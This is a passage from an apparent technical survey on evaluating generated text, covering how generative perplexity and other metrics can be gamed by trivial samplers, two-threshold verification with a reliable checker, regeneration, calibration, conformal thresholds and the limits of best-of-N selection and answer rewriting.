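A lower score can therefore mean closer agreement with the scorer or less variety. Suppose only four texts exist, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

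| Generator | Entropy | KL divergence from scorer | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same probabilities as the scorer | 1.28 | 0 | 1.28 |
| First two texts, half the time each | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.06 |
| Always the first text | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The last generator diverges most from the scorer but gets the best score, because its entropy falls by more than its divergence rises. No generator can score better, since an average of negative log-probabilities can't be lower than the lowest of them. The best possible generator under this measure always outputs the scorer's most probable text.

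Ordinary perplexity on held-out text avoids this problem because the text comes from a fixed collection of real writing. The entropy of that writing is the same for every model under test, so only the divergence can change the ranking.

In *Generative Frontiers*, Pynadath, Shi and Zhang (2026) had already used the identity to explain why rankings of diffusion models were so unstable. If the divergence stays fixed and the entropy per token falls by δ, perplexity is multiplied by $e^{-\delta}$, so a drop of 0.1 lowers it by about 10%. Small changes in sampling temperature completely changed the ranking of three diffusion models. Pynadath and colleagues recommend running each model at many temperatures and comparing perplexities only at equal variety.

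### Four samplers without training

Franca and Tong's four samplers use only counts of tokens and phrases from the training text. They have no learned parameters and never query the scorer.

- Top-k picks every token independently from the k most common ones, according to frequency.
- Mirror writes the first half of a text in the same way, then copies it to make the second half.
- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and cycles through the list. Its output is the same every time.
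- Phrase bank strings together random five-token phrases from the m most common ones.

The next table gives results for texts of 1,024 tokens. The real texts come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Unigram entropy is the entropy of the token frequencies within each text, averaged over texts. A text that repeats one token has an entropy of 0, and a text that uses 400 tokens equally often has an entropy of log 400, or 5.99.

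| Source | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Real text | 17.1 | 5.48 |
| Plaid, a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters | 20.7 | 5.32 |
| MDLM, a trained model | 110.5 | 5.64 |
| Periodic, k = 400 | 19.6 | 5.93 |
| Mirror, k = 5,000 | 40.8 | 5.20 |
| Phrase bank, m = 5,000 | 60.7 | 4.63 |
| Top-k, k = 64 | 99.9 | 3.78 |

Periodic's text begins with a comma, "the", a full stop, "to", "of", "and", "a" and "in". Its perplexity is still better than Plaid's and close to that of real text. Of the 12 trained models, only CoBit-M scored lower, at 19.3. On a collection of short news texts, a cycle through 64 tokens scored 29.4, compared with 56.9 for real text and 72.1 for the best trained model.

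The cycle probably scores well because GPT-2 can predict every pass through the word list except the first. If the later passes added nothing to the loss, the first 400 tokens would need a perplexity of about 2,000 to produce the overall score of 19.6. With the same first-pass perplexity, a cycle of 200 tokens would score about 4.4. Franca and Tong measured scores from 4.73 to 7.14 for shorter cycles, with unigram entropies of 5.18 to 5.64, so the low score does not depend on one particular choice of k.

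### Why the word-variety check fails

Researchers began reporting unigram entropy to expose repetitive text. *RangeSWA* (2026), for example, marks one model's results as low in diversity if unigram entropy falls below 5, and warns that heavy repetition can lower perplexity. Periodic easily passes this check because its list contains 400 different tokens.

The unigram entropy check measures word variety within each text, while the entropy in the identity measures how varied the generator's outputs are as whole texts. A generator that always writes "A B C D" has a unigram entropy of log 4, or 1.39, but an output entropy of zero. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open CDLM*, got the same result with good prose. They searched real passages for one with low perplexity and above-average word variety, then copied it 512 times. The copies scored better than the real collection on both measures,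 with a perplexity of 6.43 against 15.14 and a unigram entropy of 5.735 against 5.443.

They also prove that three texts are enough to match a finite collection's scores on these two measures, if all its texts have the same scored length. Each text can be plotted as a point, with its average loss on one axis and its unigram entropy on the other. The collection's average is a weighted average of at most three of these points. A generator that writes only those texts, using the weights as probabilities, has exactly the same two scores. Testing more samples does not help distinguish the generator from the collection, because it only measures the same two averages more precisely.

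Subtracting the output entropy would correct this and leave the KL divergence, but nobody can estimate that entropy from an ordinary test. If a generator writes 1,024 different texts, the simplest estimate is log 1,024, or 6.93, whether the generator could have written thousands of texts or billions.

Franca and Tong tried a substitute, position-wise entropy, which measures how much the token at each position varies from one text to the next. It is zero for Periodic, so dividing the perplexity by the exponential of this entropy removes the cycle's advantage. The correction fails for Mirror. Suppose a generator chooses two tokens by coin toss and copies them. Each of the four positions has an entropy of 0.69, for a total of 2.77, but only four texts are possible, so the output entropy is 1.39. Position-wise entropy therefore overstates Mirror's variety, and Mirror's adjusted score is better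 than that of every trained model.

Unigram entropy can be a poor stand-in for output entropy, though Pynadath and colleagues defend it on the grounds that it approximates the average position-wise entropy, which limits how varied the output can be. For Periodic, unigram entropy is 5.93 and average position-wise entropy is 0. Periodic is an artificial case, but CoBit-M has a similar problem. Its unigram entropy of 5.39 is close to that of real text, but its Self-BLEU, which measures how much the texts in a collection overlap, is 0.545, compared with 0.050 for real text. More refinement steps lowered CoBit-M's perplexity and made its texts more alike.

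### Measures that compare whole collections

Other measures compare a large set of generated texts with a large set of real ones. MAUVE clusters the texts from both sets by their GPT-2 representations and compares how each set is distributed across the clusters. A score near 1 means a close match. Energy distance compares features such as the entities a text mentions, and lower values are better.

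Franca and Tong added a measure based on KL divergence, the Jeffreys coding divergence (JCD). They fit one compression program to real text and another to generated text, then count the extra bits each uses to compress new text of the other kind. Real text takes many extra bits if the generator leaves out much of what people write, and generated text does if it contains things people rarely write. The two counts estimate the KL divergence in its two directions, and JCD is their average, in bits per byte.

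| Source | MAUVE (high is good) | Energy distance (low is good) | JCD (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid | 0.896 | 0.433 | 0.080 |
| CoBit-M | 0.307 | 2.393 | 0.456 |
| Periodic | 0.004 | 28.601 | 3.972 |
| Mirror | 0.006 | 11.191 | 0.479 |
| Phrase bank | 0.010 | 8.667 | 0.884 |
| Top-k | 0.004 | 84.266 | 4.783 |

All three measures rank the four samplers below every trained model on OpenWebText, though JCD places Mirror only just below CoBit-M. JCD's compressors use at most 2.5 bytes of preceding text, so they can detect odd spelling and word fragments but not an incoherent argument. Two other measures in the same benchmark ranked some of the samplers' nonsense above text from trained models. One of them, which compares short character sequences, ranked Mirror above two trained models.

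Jiang and colleagues' own measure, Kernel Text Discrepancy (KTD), has a similar weakness. It compares GPT-2's representations of the tokens in the two collections, and a lower score is better. Copies of one passage scored 1.020, while a second set of real texts scored close to zero. But a mixture of texts that repeat themselves and texts stitched from unrelated passages scored only 0.029, about the same as the better trained diffusion models.

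These measures also need a collection of texts, so a system that has to accept or reject a single answer can't use them. Franca and Tong used 1,024 texts on each side of the comparison. With only 128, every trained model's MAUVE score was higher.

### Length, repetition and punctuation

Earlier work had shown perplexity's weaknesses with individual texts. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of 2,786 passages from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. They expected similar scores because the text was uniformly good, but most passages under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000. Scores fell as passages got longer and became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

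Averaging over tokens removes the automatic penalty for length, but the first tokens of a text are still hard to predict because they have little context. Two sentences about the emperor Nero had perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately and 60.6 when scored together, so the second sentence's perplexity must have dropped to about 40 when it followed the first. A single threshold would therefore reject short answers more often than long ones of the same quality.

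Wang and colleagues then damaged the passages by repeating their last few tokens.

| Change | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last 5 tokens repeated 3 times | 21.9 | 0.9% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating a single token raised the perplexity of most passages, as it should, but the average fell, presumably because a few passages with very high perplexity dominated it. Longer repetition lowered the perplexity of almost every passage, and the most heavily damaged text had the lowest perplexity.

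Removing only the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169.3 to 279.5, with the largest changes in short sentences. Formatting can also lower perplexity. When Jiang and colleagues doubled the spaces in real texts, the average fell from 26.0 to 14.3.

### Filtering one text at a time

The identity describes an average over all of a generator's outputs. A filter computes $-\log R(x)$ for one text, so its score has no entropy term. The loss of variety matters mainly when the output is a dataset or a set of stories, since someone who needs one correct answer loses nothing if the system would give the same answer again.

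However, a filter based on perplexity also favors predictable text. Periodic's output never changes, so every copy scores 19.6, and a filter that accepts perplexities below 20 would accept the word list every time. A check for repetition would catch the list, since about 60% of its four-token sequences occur earlier in the text.

Filtering by perplexity also changes the collection as a whole. From a pool of real passages, Jiang and colleagues kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity under GPT-2. Average perplexity fell from 26.0 to 13.4, although no passage had changed. Unigram entropy fell slightly, from 4.28 to 4.18, and MAUVE fell from 0.960 to 0.934. The loss of variety was mild, but a developer who saw only the perplexity might think the filter had removed a lot of bad text.

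The same reasoning applies to any score that grades texts separately, including a judge's. The average over a generator's output can never exceed the score of its best text, so repeating that text is always optimal. Judges did at least recognize the nonsense: three of the four language models that Franca and Tong tried ranked all four samplers below every trained model. (How far judges themselves favor predictable text is a separate question.)

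Human ratings suggest that a filter should reject text with either very high or very low probability. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked 146 crowdworkers to rate texts across a wide range of probabilities. Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, then fell. For the 30-token texts in their main experiment, −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. Among the continuations of a complaint about a phone menu, one with a log-probability of −229 contained strings of random letters, one at −86 was reasonable, and one at −23 copied the prompt.

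Setting an upper limit on probability at the turning point removed less than 0.5% of the model's samples. Likelihood still wasn't a good guide to quality below that limit, since a sampler that favored the most probable of the remaining texts did worse than ordinary token-by-token methods. In *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) proposed that good text carries about as much information as human language does on average, and found preliminary support in human ratings. Data cleaners have also used both upper and lower limits. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes keeping scanned French text only if its perplexity was between 10 and 1,000.

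Perplexity is still useful for finding damaged text. When Jiang and colleagues replaced 13 tokens in the middle of each 128-token passage with tokens from another passage, average perplexity rose from 26.0 to 44.2. Splitting each passage into four blocks and rearranging them raised it to 49.6. MAUVE hardly changed in either case. When only a tenth of the passages had tokens replaced, average perplexity rose only to 27.4, but a filter that scores each passage separately would not average the damaged passages with the undamaged ones.

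Scanning errors are a natural target. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a multilingual collection of scanned books in which tables and margin notes often come out garbled. Its pipeline scores each paragraph by the number of bits a language model needs per byte of text, so text that is hard to predict scores high. Perplexity would be harder to compare across languages, because a tokenizer may split one language into many more tokens than another. Text in the wrong language can also stand out, since English usually scores high under a model trained mainly on French, although the Lucie pipeline also used a separate language detector.

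Generative perplexity also ranks ordinary trained models by fluency much as judges do. Across Franca and Tong's 12 trained models, its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with that of Nemotron, their most decisive judge (1 would mean the same order). Adding the four nonsense samplers lowered the correlation to 0.46. These correlations compare rankings of whole models, so they do not show how often perplexity and the judge would agree about a single text.

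## Verification with two thresholds: when to accept, reject or regenerate

With one threshold, a system keeps the outputs that score above it and discards or regenerates the rest. A newer design uses two thresholds and sends outputs that score between them to a slower, more reliable checker. The extra step is there because regeneration can't make up for a judge's mistakes.

### What regeneration changes

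Suppose a generator writes one output for each of 1,000 prompts, and 20% of the outputs are bad. A judge flags 80% of the bad outputs and 10% of the good ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Good outputs | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| All outputs | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The filter lowers the share of bad outputs from 20% to 5.3% (40 of 760). It also leaves 240 prompts without an answer, and a third of the flagged outputs were good.

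Now the system regenerates the 240 flagged outputs, and the new ones are of the same quality as before. The judge passes about 182 of them, and about 10 of those, again 5.3%, are bad. After this round 942 prompts have an answer, and after another round 986 do. Each batch that passes has the same share of bad answers, so by the time every prompt has an answer, the number of bad answers has risen from 40 to about 53.

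If a fraction p of the generator's outputs are good, and the judge passes good outputs with probability a and bad ones with probability b, the share of accepted outputs that are good is

$$\frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}.$$

The probability that an accepted answer is correct depends on p but not on the number of attempts. For a prompt that the generator gets right only 1% of the time, that probability with the same judge is 0.009/(0.009 + 0.198), or 4.3%, so about 96% of the accepted answers are wrong. Because the judge passes 21% of attempts, the system will still accept an answer within ten attempts 90% of the time.

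Flagged prompts also tend to be harder than average, so assuming equal quality is optimistic. In the opposite extreme case, the generator is always right on 800 of the prompts and always wrong on the other 200. The first round gives the same result, but the 240 flagged prompts consist of 160 that the generator always gets wrong and 80 that it always gets right. If the judge's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, the second round adds 32 bad answers and 72 good ones, and the bad share of all accepted answers rises to 8.3%. If the system keeps going until every prompt has an answer, 20% of the answers are bad, the same share as with no filter.

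### Resampling against imperfect tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this problem in code. They used two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, with each benchmark's own unit tests as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much more extensive tests. In one task, a program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

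Weaker models produced more of these false accepts. A model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its accepted programs that are correct, however much computing power it uses to make more attempts. For many of the weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues also penalized false accepts. A correct program scored one point, no answer scored zero, and a faulty program that passed the tests lost a set number of points. With a four-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for each of the four models they plotted, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for false accepts, the best number of attempts was zero.

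Their simplified mathematical model shows why more attempts can do harm. For Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, they count 58% of tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the faulty ones. With these values, a program accepted on the first attempt is correct 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third, because each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. If accepting a faulty program loses as many points as accepting a correct one gains, the third attempt loses points on average.

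The best limit on attempts varies between models. For the Code Llama models, the rate of false accepts rose slowly, so many more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low. The ceiling also disappears if the verifier never accepts a bad output, as with a program that checks formal proofs.

### Three actions instead of two

Since more attempts don't raise the quality of accepted answers, a system needs a better check. A person or a much stronger model may provide one, but at too high a price to use on every output. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, worked out when the better check is worth paying for. They assume a calibrated score W, so that an output with a score of 0.7 has a 70% chance of being good, and they compare the expected cost of three actions:

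| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept | $\lambda_1(1-W)/\alpha_0$ |
| Reject | $\lambda_2 W/\alpha_1$ |
| Ask the reliable checker | 1 |

Here $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the overall shares of bad and good outputs, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the weights the developer puts on false accepts and false rejects. With 20% bad outputs and both weights at 2, the loss is 10(1 − W) for accepting and 2.5W for rejecting. A false accept is therefore as bad as running ten checks, and a false reject is as bad as running two and a half.

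At a score of 0.95, accepting has a loss of 0.5 and is the best action. At 0.2, rejecting has the same loss and is best. At 0.7, accepting has a loss of 3 and rejecting 1.75, so the system should run the check, which has a loss of 1. The system should reject below 0.4, accept above 0.9 and run the check in between. The best policy always has this form, because accepting gets less risky as the score rises and rejecting gets more risky. The middle zone can be empty. With both weights at 1, the two thresholds meet at 0.8 and running the check never reduces the total loss.

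A calibrated score can still be useless. If 80% of outputs are good, a verifier that gives every output a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, but if the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.9, every score falls between them and every output goes to the checker. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also want scores to be sharp, meaning often close to 0 or 1.

### Updating the thresholds

Scores are seldom calibrated in practice, and the prompts a system receives change over time. Kiyani and colleagues designed an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it goes, for a single verifier. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extended it to several verifiers in October 2026. Their method, OMVV, works as follows:

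1. The generator writes several candidate answers to a question, and the system considers them one at a time.
2. The system picks one of its low-cost verifiers at random, favoring those with a better record.
3. The verifier gives the answer a score u. The system combines this with a, the share of the other candidates that agree with the answer, into $s = \sigma(\beta_0 + \beta_1 u + \beta_2 a)$, where σ is the sigmoid function. It fits the three coefficients to the checker's past verdicts.
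4. The system accepts the answer if s is above the upper threshold and rejects it if s is at or below the lower one. In between, it asks the reliable checker and follows its verdict.
5. The system also sends a small random share of the accepted and rejected answers to the checker.
6. After each check, it updates the thresholds of the verifier it used.

Without the random checks in step 5, a threshold that is too lenient could let bad answers through indefinitely, because the system would never detect them.

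When the checker finds a bad answer, the upper threshold $\tau_A$ changes to

$$\tau_A + \eta\,\frac{\mathbf{1}[s > \tau_A] - \alpha}{q}.$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[s > \tau_A]$ is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The target false-accept rate is α, the step size is η, and q is the probability that the system checks an answer in the zone where this one fell. With a target of 20%, a step size of 0.01 and random checks on 10% of accepted answers, a bad answer found among the accepted ones raises the threshold by 0.01 × 0.8/0.1, or 0.08. A bad answer in the middle zone, where q is 1, lowers it by 0.002.

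Dividing by q makes each randomly checked answer also count for the nine or so that went unchecked. On average, each bad answer that gets through raises the upper threshold by 0.008, and each one that doesn't lowers it by 0.002. These changes balance when one bad answer in five gets through, which is the target. Good answers move the lower threshold in the same way, and the program keeps the two thresholds from crossing.

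OMVV learns from the random checks but does not use them to reverse a decision, so an accepted answer stays accepted even if the checker finds it wrong. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm follows the checker's verdict in such cases, which seems better for a working product because the check has already been run.

The choice of verifier depends on a second calculation. Each verifier has a loss

$$\ell = \lambda(s - g)^2 + (1-\lambda)c,$$

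where g is the checker's verdict (1 for good, 0 for bad), c is the verifier's cost and λ sets the balance between accuracy and cost. A score of 0.9 for a bad answer adds 0.81 to the squared error, and a score of 0.2 adds only 0.04. The system picks verifiers with high estimated losses less often.

### What the guarantee covers

Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the false-accept and false-reject rates stay below their targets plus some slack, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The proof makes no assumption about the questions, the generator or the quality of the verifiers. For one verifier that has handled N bad answers, the slack on the false-accept rate is

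$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{1}{\eta} + \frac{2}{q_{\min}}\right) + \sqrt{2L} + \frac{L}{3}, \qquad L = \frac{\log(4/\delta)}{N q_{\min}},$$

where $q_{\min}$ is the lowest probability of a check in any zone.

With the settings of the last example and δ at 0.05, the slack is 0.43 after 1,000 bad answers, so the theorem guarantees only an error rate below 63% for a target of 20%. After 10,000 bad answers, the guarantee tightens to 31%. The experiments on MATH problems used at most 2,000 answers, good and bad together, so the measured error rates are better evidence than the theorem.

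The guarantee also covers only the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, so most of the accepted answers can still be wrong. In the 1,000-output example, the judge accepts 20% of bad answers whether the generator is right 80% of the time or 1% of the time. It meets a 20% target in both cases, but when the generator is right 1% of the time, 96% of the accepted answers are wrong.

A second theorem compares OMVV's loss with that of the single verifier that would have been best in hindsight. OMVV's expected extra loss grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of answers. With four times as many answers, the bound on the total extra loss doubles, so the bound per answer halves.

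### Results on four tests

GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers to each question. The two verifiers were Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Hajihashemi and Shen counted a call to the smaller one as 0.1 of a call to the checker and a call to the larger one as 0.2. Easy and hard questions arrived in separate blocks, and both error targets were 20%. When a verifier was used alone, it used Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm. Each cell in the table gives the results for the smaller verifier alone, the larger verifier alone and OMVV, in that order.

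| Test | Problems solved (%) | False accepts (%) | False rejects (%) | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 67.8 / 69.8 / 73.3 | 77 / 58 / 16 | 8 / 8 / 19 | 0.37 / 0.34 / 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0 / 72.5 / 85.5 | 56 / 84 / 18 | 16 / 2 / 20 | 0.37 / 0.40 / 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 80.3 / 80.5 / 83.3 | 40 / 33 / 20 | 4 / 17 / 20 | 0.29 / 0.34 / 0.28 |
| Algebra | 92.7 / 93.8 / 96.7 | 48 / 26 / 14 | 46 / 56 / 11 | 0.27 / 0.37 / 0.26 |

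OMVV met both targets on every test, at 26% to 37% of the cost of sending every answer to the checker. Each verifier used alone missed the false-accept target on every test. One difficulty on MATH was that the Qwen verifiers scored even incorrect answers about 0.83 on average. Agreement among the five candidates provided a second signal. Hajihashemi and Shen attribute OMVV's performance to the combination of choosing between verifiers, adjusting their scores and using the checker selectively, but these results do not show how much each part contributed.

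The lower cost on MATH is also doubtful. OMVV reportedly picked the smaller verifier with probability 0.551 on easy problems and 0.190 on hard ones. At those rates, the verifiers alone would cost at least 0.145 per answer, and calls to the checker add 0.195. The total would be at least 0.34 instead of the reported 0.31, making it about the same as the cost of using only the larger verifier.

The meaning of "correct" varies between tests. For the logic puzzles and algebra, a program compared each answer with the known solution. For MATH and TriviaQA, GPT-4o served as the "reliable" checker, so the error rates on those tests measure disagreement with GPT-4o's judgments.

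### When a second check adds little

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, tested several thresholds for asking a second checker. Their system merges instruction files that different people wrote for AI agents. A model decides whether two instructions conflict, compete, repeat each other or are compatible, and states its confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, a second call looks at the pair again with a more skeptical prompt. (For a plain yes-or-no judge, requiring a confidence of 0.8 amounts to setting two thresholds, at 0.2 and 0.8.)

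| Confidence threshold | Pairs checked again | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 19.6% | 3.8% |
| 0.65 | 34.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.80 | 61.3% | 10.6% |

The highest threshold tripled the number of second checks, yet the success rate of agents using the merged instructions varied by at most 0.6 percentage points. Measured against human labels, the system found 49 of the 60 incompatible pairs at both 0.50 and 0.80, with 10 false alarms at 0.50 and 8 at 0.80. The two-threshold rule assumes that the second check can resolve cases the first leaves uncertain. Here both checks used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so the second was not clearly more reliable than the first, which likely explains why the threshold made little difference.

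### Regenerating before the answer is finished

A system can also regenerate part of an answer before it finishes writing. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with DiVR, a verifier for diffusion models that write in blocks of 32 tokens. DiVR was trained on the generator's own attempts, and it predicts from an unfinished text whether the final answer will be correct. If a block scores below 0.5, the generator writes four alternatives. The system takes the one with the highest score, or keeps the original if none scores higher.

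In one GSM8K problem, a pair of shoes costs 80 dollars and a handbag costs 20 dollars less than three times that. The first block stated that 3 × 80 = 220 and scored 0.019. Three of the four alternatives scored between 0.016 and 0.395. The fourth correctly calculated 240, scored 0.990 and led to the right answer, 220.

The first block's score alone was fairly informative about whether a solution would be right. With a generator fine-tuned on GSM8K, it was below the threshold for 76% of the solutions that would end up wrong and 22% of those that would end up right. The generator solved 69% of the problems, so about 39% of the flagged solutions would have been right anyway. These false alarms did limited harm because the original block remained a candidate. Over the whole test, DiVR corrected 154 wrong answers and made 20 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8% at 2.1 times the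 compute.

Oh and colleagues then kept the procedure the same and replaced the score, choosing the best threshold for each one on separate development problems.

| Score | Accuracy | Compute relative to no regeneration |
|---|---|---|
| No regeneration | 68.7% | 1.0× |
| Generator's own Yes-probability | 67.9% | 3.6× |
| Generator's token confidence | 72.2% | 2.5× |
| DiVR | 78.8% | 2.1× |

The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of threshold. As DiVR's threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2%, while compute rose from 1.8× to 2.6×. The threshold had more effect on MATH-500, where 0.5 worked best.

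A follow-up on 436 unfinished solutions measured the benefit of a single regeneration. For solutions that scored below 0.1, the success rate rose from 13.9% to 26.1%. For those at 0.9 or above, it rose only from 92.4% to 93.4%. So regeneration was most useful where the score was low, but most of the low-scoring solutions still failed. (Rewriting a flagged output, instead of sampling a new one, is a separate method.)

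### Calibration on labeled data

A developer with labeled outputs can convert a raw score into a probability. One common method, Platt scaling, takes the score's log-odds z and fits two numbers, a and b, so that $\sigma(az + b)$ matches the labels as closely as possible. If outputs that score 0.9 are correct only 70% of the time, the fitted curve maps 0.9 to about 0.7.

Oh and colleagues applied this calibration to DiVR's scores. The average gap between predicted and actual success fell from 9.5 to 2.1 percentage points, but the AUROC stayed at 0.913 because the calibration does not change the order of the scores. It therefore can't correct a score that ranks outputs poorly. The generator's own Yes-probability, for example, had an AUROC of only 0.589 before and after calibration.

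The calibration gap within a group can also be much larger than the overall average. After conversion, the Yes-probability had an average gap of 7.9 points across all solutions, finished and unfinished, but 26.5 points for unfinished solutions at a late stage. A developer who plans to apply a threshold at that stage needs to check calibration there.

### Absolute and relative cut-offs

An absolute cut-off flags every output that scores below a fixed value. A percentile cut-off flags a fixed share of outputs, such as the lowest 24%, the share the judge flagged in the 1,000-output example. If 500 of the next 1,000 outputs are bad, the percentile rule still flags 240, so at least 260 bad outputs pass. If only 50 are bad, it still flags 240, including at least 190 good ones. With an absolute cut-off and the same error rates as before, the judge would flag 450 outputs in the first case and 135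 in the second.

If a new generator or subject shifts all the scores, an absolute cut-off no longer means the same thing, while a percentile cut-off is unaffected. Relative cut-offs are therefore most useful for comparing answers to the same question, as DeepConf's stopping threshold does, but they can't show that all the answers are bad.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* combines a relative score with a final check that every returned answer must pass. If the system knew each candidate's chance of passing, it should check only candidates above a break-even value τ, which satisfies

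$$c_{\mathrm{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(h - \tau, 0)] = \tau\, c_{\mathrm{rew}}.$$

Here h is a candidate's chance of passing, $c_{\mathrm{ver}}$ is the compute needed to check a candidate, and $c_{\mathrm{rew}}$ is the compute needed to generate and score one. Suppose a check takes 5 units of compute and generating and scoring a candidate takes 1. Half the candidates have a 60% chance of passing, and the other half have a 10% chance. The break-even value of h is 0.43, so the system should check only the candidates with a 60% chance. Finding a correct answer then takes 11.7 units on average, compared with 17.1 if the system checks every candidate.

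In practice these chances are unknown. The paper's algorithm, ADAP, assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It generates small batches first and then larger ones, and checks the top-ranked candidates after each batch. Among problems with at least one correct candidate, it used 2.9 times less compute on competition math and 5.5 times less on programming than the best fixed plan that also solved them all.

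### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods use labeled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Suppose a developer scores 99 outputs known to be bad and sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score. If a new bad output comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5%. This holds even if the scores barely separate good outputs from bad ones, but the threshold is then so high that few good outputs pass.

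The 5% limit applies to a single attempt. If the system regenerates each rejected answer and the generator produces ten bad ones in a row, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40% when the attempts are independent. To keep the total risk at 5% over ten attempts, the limit for each attempt has to be 0.5%, which requires at least 199 labeled bad outputs instead of 19.

The guarantee also fails if new outputs differ from the labeled ones. OMVV avoids that assumption, but it has to keep paying for checks.

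To limit the share of accepted outputs that are bad, the developer needs labels for accepted outputs. If a random sample of 300 accepted outputs contains no bad ones, the true share is below 1% with 95% confidence. The developer has to fix the threshold before looking at those labels, because trying many thresholds on the same sample and keeping the one that looks best makes a lucky result more likely.

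### Choosing harder by a flawed score

Best-of-N needs no threshold, but it relies more heavily on the score as N grows. One way to measure this is the KL divergence between the distribution of selected outputs and the generator's ordinary distribution, with the selected outputs first. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an upper bound that Beirami and colleagues proved:

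$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{best-of-}n \,\|\, \text{generator}) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The bound is exact only in the idealized case where the generator never produces the same output twice and no two outputs have the same score. In that case, an output that ranks above a fraction $u$ of the generator's outputs is $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely to appear after selection as before. The average logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

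The bound grows slowly, but quality can still fall sharply. Suppose 60% of a generator's outputs are good and score 0.9, 39% are bad and score 0.3, and 1% are bad but contain something that causes the scorer to wrongly give them 1.0.

| N | Upper bound on KL divergence | Chance that the selected output is good |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 94% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 85% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 53% |
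| 256 | 4.55 | 8% |

As the pools grow, the average score keeps rising, but quality rises and then falls once the pools are large enough to contain a misleading output. Cobbe and colleagues' system had a similar problem with more than about 400 solutions.

Some flawed scores don't have this effect. Wahi points out that if a score is too high by the same amount for every output, it still ranks them correctly, so selecting more strictly does no harm. The KL bound can't distinguish the two cases, because it limits how far selection moves the distribution but doesn't measure whether the move is an improvement.

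In the invented example, a threshold is safer than best-of-N with a large N. If the system returns the first output that scores above 0.85, only 1 in 61 accepted outputs is bad, however many attempts it takes. With the same generator and scores, best-of-256 returns a bad output 92% of the time.

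## LLM-as-an-Improver: rewriting answers that score low

Repair revises a flagged output using the judge's critique, whereas regeneration discards both and starts over. Repair can fix a mistake that the generator would repeat in a fresh sample, but it can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

### When rewriting pays

If a rewrite fixes 30% of bad outputs and spoils 15% of good ones, rewriting all 1,000 outputs from the previous section (800 good and 200 bad) fixes 60 and spoils 120, a net loss of 60 good answers. The judge in that example flagged 160 of the bad outputs and 80 of the good ones. Rewriting only the flagged outputs fixes 48 and spoils 12, a net gain of 36.

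Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Inference Expansion for Evaluator-Guided Test-Time Reasoning*, give the general rule. If a draft is good with probability A, and a rewrite fixes a bad draft with probability p and spoils a good one with probability q, another rewrite is worthwhile when

$$(1-A)\,p - A\,q > \lambda c,$$

where c is the compute it uses and λ the price of compute. If compute is free, the break-even point is A = p/(p + q), which is two thirds for the invented rates. Of all 1,000 outputs, 80% are good, so rewriting them all does harm. Only a third of the flagged outputs are good, so rewriting those helps.

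The better the generator, the harder it is for rewriting to raise accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) points out that if 95% of answers are already right, rewriting that spoils more than 1 in 19 of the correct answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to current reasoning models, which answer most questions correctly on the first attempt.

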